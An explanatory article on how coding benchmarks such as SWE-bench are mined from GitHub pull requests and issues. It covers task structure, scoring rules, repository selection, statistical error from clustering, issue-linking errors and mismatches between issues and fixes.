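# Building evaluation benchmarks from mined pull requests and linked issues: repository selection, filtering, labelling and the risks to validity

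## What a mined benchmark task consists of

A mined benchmark tests AI coding models on tasks taken from the history of real software projects. Its builders look for cases where someone reported a problem and someone else fixed it and added automated tests. They restore the project to its state just before the fix, give a model the report, and run the tests on the code it produces. The best-known example, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), contains 2,294 tasks built this way from 12 popular Python projects. Several later benchmarks copy its design, and some even use the same names for their data fields.

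### The raw material

The projects are on GitHub, a website that hosts software and the discussion around it. A repository is a project's files and the record of every change to them. Each saved change is a commit, with an identifier that anyone can use to return the files to their exact state at that point. A diff lists the differences between two states line by line, with a plus sign before each added line and a minus sign before each removed one. A patch is a diff saved in a form that a program can apply to another copy of the files.

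People report bugs or request features by opening an issue, a numbered ticket with a title, a description and a thread of comments. To change the code, a contributor opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of commits with an explanation. The project's maintainers review it, often ask for revisions, and either merge it into the project or reject it. Contributors commonly write a phrase such as "fixes #24" in the pull request, which benchmark builders can use to match it to the issue that prompted it.

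A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of a program and checks the result. Well-run projects require them. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, is typical. *Writing Tests*, in its contributors' guide, requires tests for all new functionality and allows no merge until every test passes. Benchmark builders could not mine tasks without this practice, because each task needs a fix that was submitted with its own test.

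The system under test is now usually a coding agent, which is a language model that a program runs in a loop, executing the commands the model writes and feeding back the output. In the first SWE-bench experiments, a search tool instead picked out some files and the model wrote its patch in a single pass. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes a run in which SWE-agent, an early open-source agent, tried to fix a wrong answer that SymPy gave for a division of polynomials. The agent searched for the relevant function, wrote a small test case that reproduced the error, and edited the division logic. The edit caused runaway recursion, so the agent added more code to contain it, which led to further and less related errors. The final, incorrect patch gave the expected output on the agent's own test cases but failed the project's hidden unit test for the `div` method.

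### Four parts from one pull request

A task has four parts:

1. The codebase at the base commit, that is, the repository as it stood just before the pull request.
2. The problem statement, which is the title and description of the linked issue. If the pull request closed several issues, the builders join their texts.
3. The tests that decide whether a solution counts.
4. The gold patch, the human contributor's own fix, which serves as the reference solution.

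The model receives the codebase and the problem statement. It sees neither the tests nor the gold patch.

The tests and the gold patch come from the same pull request, and a crude rule based on file paths separates them. Jimenez and colleagues put changes to any file whose path contains a word like "test" or "testing" into the test patch, and all other changes into the gold patch. In the task `flask-4045`, from the web framework Flask, the pull request made the program raise an error when a certain name contains a dot. The change to `src/flask/blueprints.py` went into the gold patch and the change to `tests/test_basic.py` into the test patch. Nobody has to read the code to apply this rule, so it scales to thousands of pull requests. However, the gold patch includes everything the contributor changed outside the test files, including any tidying unrelated to the issue.

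Next, the builders apply the test patch to the old codebase and run the tests, then apply the gold patch and run them again. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test, which checks for the requested change. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, used to catch solutions that break existing behaviour. The builders discard candidates with no fail-to-pass tests. This is one of several filters that cut roughly 90,000 pull requests to the final 2,294 tasks.

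This information is stored in a record, whose fields the SWE-bench documentation lists as `base_commit`, `problem_statement`, `patch` (the gold patch), `test_patch`, `FAIL_TO_PASS` and `PASS_TO_PASS`, plus metadata such as the date and software version. The median SWE-bench task has a problem statement of 140 words and a codebase of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. Its gold patch changes about 15 lines, usually inside one function. It has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so typically only one test function checks that the issue is fixed.

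### A sound task from start to finish

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a SymPy task as a good example. The issue concerns `kernS`, a function meant to turn a string such as `2*(x + y)` into a mathematical expression without SymPy automatically multiplying out the bracket. When the reporter called it on `(2*x)/(x-1)`, it crashed with the error that the variable `kern` had been "referenced before assignment". The issue contains little more than the three lines of code that trigger the crash, the line where it occurs, and the error message.

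A solver has to work out how `kernS` handles brackets. The function marks certain brackets by putting a space in front of them, then replaces each space with an invented name, stored in `kern`, that occurs nowhere else in the string. SymPy treats this name as another symbol, which blocks the unwanted multiplication, and `kernS` removes it at the end. The string `(2*x)/(x-1)` contains no bracket that needs marking, so the function never creates `kern`, and a later line that checks whether `kern` occurs in the string refers to a variable that does not exist. In more recent SymPy code, reproduced in pyfemtet's *Source code for sympy.core.sympify*, that line is inside the branch that creates `kern`, so the function skips it when no bracket needs marking.

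The pull request added one line to an existing test function called `test_kernS`:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The call crashes on the old code, so `test_kernS` fails. After the repair, the call returns the right expression and the test passes, so `test_kernS` is a fail-to-pass test.

When a model submits a patch, the grader restores the base commit, installs SymPy in an environment prepared for that version, applies the test patch and then the model's patch, and runs the test file. It never compares the model's code with the gold patch. A model might leave the faulty line where it is and have `kernS` return the ordinary parsed expression as soon as it finds no bracket to mark. This solution would correctly pass, even though the gold patch probably looks nothing like it.

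The task is sound because the test checks the exact input the reporter complained about and requires nothing that the issue leaves out. The developers OpenAI hired to review the task gave it the best possible rating for both the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the test.

### The scoring rule

A model resolves a task if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes once its patch is in place. The notation of Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, lets one write this compactly. Let R be the codebase at the base commit, X* the gold patch and X̂ the model's patch. R ∘ X is the codebase after applying patch X, and exec(s, R) is the outcome, P or F, of running test s on codebase R. Then:

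- s is fail-to-pass if exec(s, R) = F and exec(s, R ∘ X*) = P
- s is pass-to-pass if exec(s, R) = P and exec(s, R ∘ X*) = P
- X̂ resolves the task if exec(s, R ∘ X̂) = P for every s in either set

The resolve rate, the number that appears on leaderboards, is the share of tasks resolved.

The grader counts a test that is missing from the output as failed, so a patch that makes a test file crash on loading fails every test in that file. If a patch does not apply, the grader tries once to repair its formatting, and scores the task zero if the repaired patch does not apply either. It ignores tests that fail after the gold patch, whether or not they passed before it. The grader runs only the test files that the test patch touches, so a model could break a feature whose tests are in another file and still get full credit.

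A patch that only partly succeeds scores zero. Jimenez and colleagues call such a patch "Breaking Resolved" if it passes all the fail-to-pass tests but breaks some existing behaviour, and "Partially Resolved" if it preserves existing behaviour but delivers only some of the new behaviour.

The rule is exact, but test results don't always show whether the code is correct. A false rejection is a correct solution that fails the tests. For example, a test may require a function name or the wording of a warning that the issue never mentioned, so that only someone who had seen the original pull request could comply. A false acceptance is a wrong or incomplete solution that passes the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from SymPy, `sympy-22714`. Creating a point in the plane crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates when SymPy's automatic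 evaluation was off. A patch from the coding tool CodeStory passed the benchmark's tests. But SymPy should still raise that error when a coordinate really is complex, and an additional test showed that it did so with the gold patch but not with CodeStory's.

False rejections lower the resolve rate and false acceptances raise it. The two do not reliably cancel out, and readers cannot determine from the score alone how many of each there are.

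### Where the method came from, and who relies on it

Researchers in automated program repair were collecting real bugs from project histories long before language models could attempt to fix them. Defects4J, which René Just, Darioush Jalali and Michael Ernst published in 2014, is a database of real faults in Java programs, each with a faulty version, a fixed version and at least one test that exposes the fault. SWE-bench kept this structure, added the issue text as the task description, and required the model to navigate the whole codebase on its own. It was meant to contrast with HumanEval (2021), then the standard coding benchmark for language models, whose self-contained problems mostly need only a few lines of code.

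SWE-bench appeared in 2023. SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks, followed in 2024. SWE-bench Verified, released in August of that year, contains 500 tasks that passed a developer review organised by OpenAI. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, which keep collecting fresh tasks, appeared in 2025, as did SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, which aims at longer and more realistic work. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting Verified scores, and it recommended Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, having estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates that publication to 8 July 2026.

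Model developers care about these scores partly because customers and competitors do. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, says SWE-bench is one of the benchmarks that labs love to list when they release a model. Scores have also risen fast enough to serve as a measure of progress. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench. By February 2026 the best score on the easier SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and on the public part of SWE-bench Pro the leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

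Safety teams also use these benchmarks, because an AI system that can do software work unsupervised could do many other things unsupervised. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, treated this ability as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. For safety teams, a false rejection is the more worrying error because it makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI gave the danger of underestimating its models as a reason for building Verified. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tracks frontier models on Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. The research group Epoch AI runs its own evaluations on 484 of the 500 Verified tasks, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

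## Choosing the repositories

A resolve rate measures a model's performance only on the tasks in a benchmark. Most readers want to use it to judge something wider, such as how well the model would handle their own company's code. How far the result generalizes depends first on which projects the builders mined.

In survey statistics, the population is everything one wants to draw conclusions about, the sampling frame is the list one picks from, and the sample is what one ends up with. Jimenez and colleagues wanted to test models on real-world software engineering, but no list of that population exists, because companies keep much of their code private and nobody maintains a register of the serious projects on GitHub. So they picked from a ranking of Python packages and ended up with 12 repositories. A score on those 12 can be a poor guide to performance across the population because the ranking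 leaves out whole kinds of software, because the picks from it were unrepresentative, or both.

### The lists builders pick from

To choose repositories for SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started with the 5,000 most downloaded libraries of August 2023 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They took the top 100, found each one's GitHub repository and checked that its licence allowed free use. They published pull request counts only for the final 12 repositories, so the counts don't show why the other packages dropped out. The 12 are mostly tools that programmers use to build other software (web frameworks, plotting and scientific libraries, a testing framework and a code checker), and none is a phone app or a payroll system.

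Other builders choose repositories by their stars, which GitHub users click to bookmark a repository or show appreciation. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected issues from 12 repositories in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, each with more than 2,500 stars. *SIExBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bugs that leak passwords and other sensitive data, started with the 500 most-starred repositories in each of Python and Java. It then removed any that were archived, unlicensed or copies of another repository, and any that did not use GitHub's issues or pull requests.

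A benchmark can also do without a popularity rule. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 30,000 repositories that had a permissive licence (one that lets others reuse the code with few conditions) and in which Python made up over 75% of the code. It collected 21,336 tasks from 3,468 of these repositories, and 294 tasks from 169 repositories became the benchmark. But its software found a working way to install the project for only 31% of repositories, so the sample favours projects that are easy to install.

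*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) targets actively maintained, professional projects with many users, spread over consumer apps, business software and developer tools. Its 1,865 tasks fall into a public set, a held-out set kept private to check later for overfitting, and a commercial set from codebases bought from startups. Partly to guard against memorisation, the public and held-out sets include only projects under copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. A project with a single licence therefore cannot qualify for both SWE-rebench and the open-source part of SWE-Bench Pro.

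| Benchmark | Repositories | Tasks | Average tasks per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 12 | 2,294 | 191 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public | 11 | 731 | 66 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, held-out | 12 | 858 | 72 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, commercial | 18 | 276 | 15 |
| SIExBench | 64 | 161 | 2.5 |
| SWE-rebench benchmark | 169 | 294 | 1.7 |

Pro also limits the number of tasks from each repository. Deng and colleagues describe this limit as a strict cap of 100 in one place and a range of "50-100+" in another. The commercial set must follow some other rule, since its repositories average only 15 tasks.

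### The case for popular projects

Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects because they expected these to be better maintained, with clearer guidelines for contributors, more documentation and better test coverage. Test coverage matters more for a benchmark than for most software research, because the benchmark uses the project's own tests to grade answers.

Picking repositories at random would be worse. Kalliamvakou and colleagues, in *An in-depth study of the promises and perils of mining GitHub*, found that most projects on GitHub are personal and inactive, and that almost 40% of pull requests do not appear as merged even though maintainers merged them. A builder who accepts only pull requests that GitHub records as merged will find few usable ones in a project that merges another way, even if the project is well run.

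Selecting repositories by popularity can keep out most of the junk, but it can also exclude many engineered projects. In *Curating GitHub for Engineered Software Projects*, Munaiah, Kroh and colleagues (2017) tested several ways of identifying engineered projects on 200 repositories whose status they already knew. A threshold of 10 stars had 97% precision, meaning that nearly every repository it selected was an engineered project. Its recall was 32%, so it missed about two thirds of the engineered projects. Raising the threshold can only lower recall further, and the benchmarks above use thresholds in the thousands.

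Popular projects are usually sound, but choosing only them leaves out many other sound projects. The omitted projects probably differ from the famous ones in ways that affect a model's performance, with fewer contributors, thinner documentation and less discussion on the web. The best classifier that Munaiah and colleagues built had 82% precision and 86% recall. That precision is lower than selecting by popularity gives, but a benchmark builder could easily tolerate it, since a repository without working tests yields no tasks anyway.

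Stars can also be bought. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched for accounts that star one repository and then become inactive, and for groups of accounts that star the same repositories within 30 days of each other. They identified six million suspected fake stars between July 2019 and December 2024, and 18,617 repositories that seem to have run a campaign to get them. In July 2024, the worst month, these repositories made up 16.7% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars.

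I would expect few of them to end up in a benchmark, though the figures look alarming.

Most repositories with suspected fake stars were too short-lived to build up a history of issues, fixes and tests. 84% were active for less than ten days, and 90% no longer exist on GitHub. Most probably spread malware. Only 229 had links to published packages, and three quarters of those packages had 1,235 stars or fewer, well below the threshold that Guo and colleagues used. A builder is more likely to select such a repository when setting a low threshold or looking for new projects in a fashionable field, since AI was the most common subject after spam and phishing among the surviving repositories. A more ordinary problem is that stars measure attention. Earlier studies that He and colleagues review found that star counts do not correlate highly with downloads and do not predict a project's importance.

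### How much 12 projects can cover

In 2013 Nagappan, Zimmermann and Bird, in *Diversity in Software Engineering Research*, proposed a way to measure how much of a population a sample covers. One first chooses the universe U (the population of projects) and the dimensions that matter, such as language and size. Two projects count as similar if they match on every dimension. For a category such as language, matching means having the same value. For a number such as lines of code, it means being within a factor of about three. The coverage of a sample P is then the share of the universe that is similar to at least one project in it:

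coverage(P) = |{q in U : q is similar to some p in P}| / |U|

"Diversity in Software Engineering Research" measured how much of a universe of 20,028 active open-source projects a sample covers. It compared projects on seven dimensions: main language, lines of code, number of contributors, lines changed, number of commits, age, and whether activity was rising or falling. The 207 projects that it could match from two years of papers at two leading software engineering conferences covered over 90% of the universe on each dimension separately, but only 9.15% when a match was required on all seven at once.

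Any 12 projects could cover at most 6.9% of the universe, because the project similar to the most others covered 0.574%. SWE-bench's 12 projects must cover much less than that on these dimensions, because they share a language and tend to be large. About a quarter of the projects in the universe had fewer than 2,000 lines of code, whereas the smallest SWE-bench codebase, the web library Requests, has about 30,000.

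Nagappan and colleagues stress that low coverage shows readers where a result applies, and it does not make the result wrong. The right universe may also be narrower than all software. For example, results from Django may well be relevant to a company that maintains a large Python web application.

High coverage would not make a sample representative either. If a population has 400 projects of one type and 100 of another, a representative sample has four of the first for every one of the second, while a diverse sample has equal numbers of each. The blog Shape of Code criticises Nagappan, Zimmermann and Bird for using the word "representativeness" for a method that works more like quota sampling. The criticism is partly fair. The three researchers define the word in the usual statistical way but later use it for their coverage scores. Even if a benchmark includes every kind of project, its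 overall score still depends on how many tasks each kind supplies.

### When one project supplies a third of the tasks

SWE-bench includes every task that passed its filters, so projects with long histories and many usable pull requests dominate. The table shows the number of tasks from each project and the share resolved by two models from 2023, Claude 2 and SWE-Llama 13b, which Jimenez and colleagues trained for this kind of task. In these runs, the models received the files that the gold patch edits.

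| Repository | Tasks | Share of tasks | Claude 2 | SWE-Llama 13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 850 | 37.1% | 6.15% | 5.19% |
| SymPy | 386 | 16.8% | 1.94% | 3.01% |
| scikit-learn | 229 | 10.0% | 5.41% | 3.12% |
| Sphinx | 187 | 8.2% | 5.65% | 2.25% |
| Matplotlib | 184 | 8.0% | 3.05% | 3.12% |
| pytest | 119 | 5.2% | 5.93% | 5.04% |
| xarray | 110 | 4.8% | 6.90% | 5.81% |
| Astropy | 95 | 4.1% | 3.23% | 1.06% |
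| Pylint | 57 | 2.5% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Requests | 44 | 1.9% | 15.91% | 13.64% |
| seaborn | 22 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flask | 11 | 0.5% | 0% | 9.09% |

Django and SymPy together supply 54% of the tasks. This can decide which of two models comes out ahead. Suppose model A resolves 80% of Django tasks and 50% of the tasks from every other repository, while model B resolves 60% everywhere. The usual pooled score counts every task equally:

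- Model A: (850 × 80% + 1,444 × 50%) / 2,294 = 61.1%
- Model B: 60%

If one instead works out a resolve rate for each repository and averages the 12 rates, the order reverses:

- Model A: (80% + 11 × 50%) / 12 = 52.5%
- Model B: 60%

Model A wins the pooled comparison only because more than a third of the tasks come from Django; if exactly a third did, the two models would tie.

The right average depends on what the reader wants to estimate. The pooled score estimates how often a model would succeed on a task drawn at random from this collection. The average over repositories estimates how it would do on a typical project among the 12, which is closer to what someone with a different project wants to know. But it gives a repository with very few tasks as much weight as one with many. In the actual 2023 results, Claude 2 leads SWE-Llama 13b by 4.80% to 3.97% on the pooled score, but by only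 4.66% to 4.42% on the average over repositories. SWE-Llama's 9.09% on Flask comes from a single solved task, which adds 0.76 points to its average over repositories, about three times the gap between the models on that measure.

A cap like Pro's reduces the weight of the largest repositories but discards tasks. If SWE-bench had kept at most 100 tasks per repository, Django's share would have fallen to 11% and model B would have won the pooled comparison by 60% to 53.2%. However, only 929 of the 2,294 tasks would have remained. Builders could instead keep all the tasks and publish the results for each repository, which lets readers choose their own weights.

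### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

Tasks from one repository resemble each other because they share a codebase, coding conventions, a test framework and often the same maintainers. A model that has learned how Django is organised gains an advantage on hundreds of tasks, and a fault in how the builders installed Django could invalidate many of them. The 850 Django tasks therefore provide less information about how a model performs on software in general than 850 tasks from 850 projects would.

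Take a model that resolves 60% of SWE-bench. If the tasks were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,294), or about 1.0 percentage point, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±2 points. To allow for clustering, survey statisticians multiply the variance by a design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between repositories. When repositories have different numbers of tasks, m is the sum of their squared task counts divided by the total number of tasks. For SWE-bench, m is 451, mostly because Django has so many tasks.

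Even a small ρ then has a large effect. If ρ is 0.01, meaning that resolve rates differ between repositories with a standard deviation of about 5 points, D is 5.5 and the interval widens to ±4.7 points. If ρ is 0.05, or a standard deviation of 11 points, D is 23.5 and the interval is ±9.7 points, so the 2,294 tasks would give the same precision as about 98 independent ones. With the same ρ and tasks spread fairly evenly across repositories, the 294 tasks of SWE-rebench would give an interval of about ±5.7 points. SWE-rebench would therefore give a more precise prediction of performance on an unfamiliar project, even though it has about an eighth as many tasks.

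Comparisons between models are also less reliable. Model A's pooled lead over model B was 1.1 points, but the difference ranged from +20 points on Django to −10 elsewhere. As a result, the standard error of the lead is about 7.5 points when tasks are grouped by repository. The lead therefore provides almost no evidence about which model is better on other projects.

The wider intervals are unnecessary for conclusions about these 12 repositories alone. For conclusions about software at large, they still understate the uncertainty, because the formula treats the repositories as random draws from the population. It accounts for chance variation in which repositories are drawn, but not for the bias from a list that leaves out most kinds of software.

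### Gaps between repositories, languages and private code

Later models still resolved a much larger share of tasks in some repositories than in others. On the public set of SWE-Bench Pro in autumn 2025, Deng and colleagues found some repositories where every model resolved under 10% of tasks and others where certain models exceeded 50%. They suggest that code complexity, documentation quality and problem type may explain the differences. Missing images can also contribute. In SWE-bench, 32% of Matplotlib tasks have images in the issue text, against 2% of all tasks, and the models tested in 2023 received only the text.

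Models also generally did better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript, where their scores ranged from near zero to over 30%. The public set has only 11 repositories for these four languages, so one or two difficult repositories could produce the gap, rather than the languages themselves. Isolating the effect of language would require many projects in each, with tasks of similar size and type.

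Companies care most about the comparison between public and private code, but the evidence on it is hard to interpret. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the commercial set, resolving 17.8% of tasks, and GPT-5 resolved 15.7%. For the public set, Deng and colleagues report both main results and results from runs with a $2 cost limit. GPT-5 scored 41.8% in the main results and 25.9% with the cost limit, so its drop on private code is either 26 points or 10. Claude Sonnet 4's drop is either 34 points or 9. The paper doesn't make clear which settings the commercial runs used. All six models tested on the commercial set also appear in the runs with the cost limit, and only two appear in the main results, which suggests that the smaller gaps are the fairer comparison. On that basis, Opus 4.1 dropped by 4.9 points, which is less than twice the standard error even before allowing for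 clustering.

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of enterprise codebases. It could equally reflect models having memorised public code, a different mix of languages, or harder tasks. The sellers were early-stage startups, whose code may have little in common with that of a bank or an airline. Scores on the public set have also risen greatly since the gap was measured in 2025, so that figure is a poor guide to the gap today.

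The held-out set is a cleaner test of overfitting because its builders meant it to mirror the public set while using different repositories. Chance differences between one set of 11 repositories and another of 12 could still be considerable. For a model that resolves about 60% of tasks, with ρ at 0.05 and equal numbers of tasks per repository, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets is about ±10 points, so a model could score 8 points lower on the held-out set without having overfitted.

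## Pairing pull requests with issues

After choosing repositories, builders have to work out which pull request resolved which issue. A link is a claim that a particular pull request resolves a particular issue. A mention is any reference to an issue's number, and contributors mention issues for many other reasons, such as pointing to a related discussion or reporting partial progress. If a builder mistakes a mention for a link, the tests check a different problem from the one the model was given.

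The maintainers of Go, a programming language, ran into this difference with a bot that closes certain issues after someone merges a commit for them. The bot treated any "#" followed by a number as a fix, so it closed issues even when the commit message said "Updates" before the number, which meant more work was to come. Some projects make the distinction easier with a convention for where the issue's identifier goes. HBase, a database, recommends putting it at the start of the commit message, and *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (2026) uses that position to exclude identifiers that developers included for other purposes.

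### How SWE-bench finds links

Jimenez and colleagues rely on the word before the number. Their script works in five steps:

1. It joins the pull request's title, its description and its commit messages into one text.
2. It deletes Markdown comments, which are notes in the source text that readers of the page don't see.
3. It finds every issue number, that is, every "#" followed by digits.
4. It keeps a number if the word before it is on a list that includes "closes", "fixes" and "resolves".
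5. It downloads the issues it has kept and joins their titles and descriptions to form the problem statement.

The script also records the numbers in a field called `issue_numbers`.

Applying this rule literally causes predictable errors. "Fixes #101, #102" links only #101, because no keyword comes directly before #102. "Partly fixes #101" counts as a full link. If a contributor pastes the issue's web address instead of its number, no link is created.

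Jimenez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the problem statement includes comments on the issue. In one passage they include comments written before the pull request's first commit, and in another they include only titles and descriptions. The SymPy task `sympy-20916` fits the second version, since its problem statement lacks essential code that the reporter supplied in the discussion. Leaving out the discussion keeps proposed solutions from the model, but also removes any clarification that the human contributor could read.

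### Three fixes and one description

The task `sympy-18199` concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the problem statement, the function omits the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17.

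The original pull request has "Fixes" lines for three issues, #17373, #17377 and #18212, but the problem statement contains only the last. The pull request also made the function work for composite values of p, such as 15, which is not required by the statement. A solver could reasonably stop after adding a check for the case in the statement. OpenAI found that models often made this fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

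By the published rule, the statement should contain all three issues, since each number has "Fixes" directly before it. OpenAI doesn't explain why two are missing. A small programming error could be the cause. If the script stores each number in a lookup table under the word before it, the second "Fixes" overwrites the first entry and the third overwrites the second, leaving only #18212. In that case, a contributor who had written "Fixes", "Closes" and "Resolves" would have kept all three. Whatever the cause, builders can catch such losses by comparing the issues marked for closing in a pull request with those in `issue_numbers`.

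### Fixes that nobody linked

A script can only find links that someone wrote down. Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009), in *Fair and Balanced?*, asked whether bugs with a recorded link resemble fixed bugs in general. They studied projects such as Eclipse, OpenOffice and the Apache web server, which kept bug reports in one database and code changes in another. Let B_f be all the fixed bugs and B_fl those with a link to the code that fixed them. The linked bugs are a fair sample with respect to some features f, such as severity or how long the bug stayed open, if

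p(f | B_fl) = p(f | B_f)

Bird and colleagues call a departure from this equality "bug feature bias". They compare it to the telephone polls before the 1948 US presidential election. The pollsters picked numbers at random, but wealthier people were more likely to own a telephone, so the polls over-represented wealthier people's political views.

Researchers found strong statistical evidence of bias in which bugs were linked to their fixes. According to *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010), the more severe a bug was, the less likely it was to have a link. The likelihood also varied with the experience of the developer who fixed the bug.

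Bird and colleagues could run this test because the bug databases listed fixed bugs whether or not they had a link. They could not do the same for code changes, since a fix without a link looks like any other commit. Bachmann and colleagues addressed this in *The Missing Links* (2010) by having a core developer of the Apache web server go through all 493 commits from a six-week period and identify the ones that fixed bugs. They concluded that the recorded links had serious problems, though six weeks of commits from one project can't show how large the bias is elsewhere.

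Missing links distort a benchmark score only if they are more common for some kinds of bug and models resolve those bugs at a different rate from the rest. Suppose a project has fixed 100 severe bugs and 300 minor ones, and its developers linked 30% of the severe ones and 60% of the minor ones. Severe bugs make up 25% of all fixes but only 14% of the linked ones. A model that can resolve 40% of the severe bugs and 70% of the minor ones would score 65.7% on the linked bugs and 62.5% on all of them. The 3.2-point error is modest for such a large difference in linking, but adding more tasks from the same project would not reduce it.

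Linking habits have probably improved since 2009, because GitHub can close an issue automatically when a pull request uses the right keyword, but links are still far from universal. *Understanding Bugs in Quantum Simulators* (2026) found a possible pull request for 1,433 of 3,108 closed issues. Many of the other 54% may never have needed a code change, so that figure is not an estimate of missing links. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) searched nf-core, a community that maintains scientific data pipelines, and found 5,985 candidate pairs of issues and later pull requests with similar wording but no direct link. In a manual check of 20 matches based on similarity, only seven were exact.

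Software can recover some missing links, but not reliably enough to build tasks without a further check. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an Apache Isis issue about memory errors that was fixed by a commit updating a library. The commit message, written by a language model, gave only the new version number, and an existing linking tool ranked the correct commit 249th. The paper's own system ranked a correct commit first for about 89% of issues on average across six projects, so a builder who always accepted its first choice would give roughly one issue in ten the wrong solution.

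### When the issue and the pull request disagree

Even a genuine link doesn't guarantee a fair task. The grading method assumes that the issue fully specifies the pull request's changes and that the pull request does everything the issue asks for. A mismatch between the two is called misalignment, and it affects the score mainly through the tests. If a contributor also fixes a second bug and adds a test for it, a model that fixes only the bug described in the issue will fail. Extra changes without tests don't affect the score.

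In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for mismatches between the issue and the pull request, and found them in 68 tasks (13.6%). For each task, they collected the issue and its discussion, and the pull request with its code review, commits and changed files. They grouped the mismatches into five patterns, and a second and third author reviewed the categories and settled disagreements.

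They later used the same method to label SWE-Gym, which has 2,438 Python tasks meant for training models, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in other languages. Two people judged each task independently. A task can show more than one pattern.

| Pattern | What is wrong | Verified | Multilingual | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope creep | The pull request does more than the issue requests | 22 (4.4%) | 33 (11.0%) | 428 (17.6%) |
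| Defective pull request | The fix is incomplete or causes a new bug | 30 (6.0%) | 24 (8.0%) | 150 (6.2%) |
| Incomplete specification | Later discussion adds to or changes the request | 18 (3.6%) | 13 (4.3%) | 341 (14.0%) |
| Follow-up pull request | An earlier pull request did part of the work | 3 (0.6%) | 2 (0.7%) | 109 (4.5%) |
| Unspecified literal | A test requires exact text or values missing from the issue | 1 (0.2%) | 9 (3.0%) | 387 (15.9%) |
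| Any misalignment | | 68 (13.6%) | 73 (24.3%) | 1,080 (44.3%) |

The missing issues in `sympy-18199` are a case of scope creep. The pull request in `sympy-13852` is defective because it fixed the reported bug but introduced random test failures that someone had to fix later. The Django task `django-12125` is a follow-up to a pull request that had already solved part of the problem, so the model starts from a codebase that contains part of the solution.

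Some of these patterns are more harmful than others. A model that solves the whole problem may well pass tests written for an incomplete fix, and a follow-up task can be easier than it looks. Scope creep, incomplete specification and unspecified literals most clearly threaten correct solutions, because the tests may require something that the problem statement leaves out. These three account for 41 labels. Because a task can have several labels, between 35 and 41 of the 500 tasks (7% to 8%) have at least one of the three.

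The true number could be higher. Wang and colleagues count an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer asked for missing information, and as redefined only if the maintainers agreed to change the request. These criteria miss any issue that the maintainers understood because they already knew the code, even if an outsider could not solve it. OpenAI's audit also suggests an undercount. Among 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, about 26 had tests for functionality missing from the description, which is more than the 22 cases of scope creep that Wang and colleagues found in all 500.

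The developer review that produced Verified explains only part of the difference between the three collections, because they also use different repositories. Reviewers can notice a vague issue or an oddly specific test by reading the task. They are much less likely to notice that the project had to repair the fix a month later, and defective pull requests are about as common in Verified as in the other two.

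### Does misalignment explain why models fail?

Wang and colleagues compared their labels with the results of 131 agents on the public leaderboard. Of the 34 tasks that no agent had solved, 14 (41.2%) were misaligned, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Between these extremes, the share of misaligned tasks fell steadily as the number of successful agents rose.

This pattern would appear if misalignment made tasks unfair, but also if difficult problems led to messy pull requests. A bug that is hard to understand is more likely to need a second fix, and its issue is more likely to need clarification. The same bug would be hard even for a model given a perfect problem statement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation is not causal evidence. A better test would be to add the missing requirements to the 14 unsolved tasks and run the same agents again.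 If the agents still failed, the problem statements would not have been the main obstacle.

Misalignment can't fully explain why tasks went unsolved, because 20 of the 34 unsolved tasks had none. Of the 68 misaligned tasks, 54 were solved by at least one agent. Some of those agents may have guessed the unstated requirement or remembered the original fix. In other tasks, the misalignment may not have affected the tests.

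Removing the 68 tasks raised the agents' resolve rates by 2.77 percentage points on average, with changes ranging from a fall of 0.24 points to a rise of 4.49. These tasks are 13.6% of the benchmark, so the agents must have resolved them about 20 points less often than the others on average (2.77 / 0.136).

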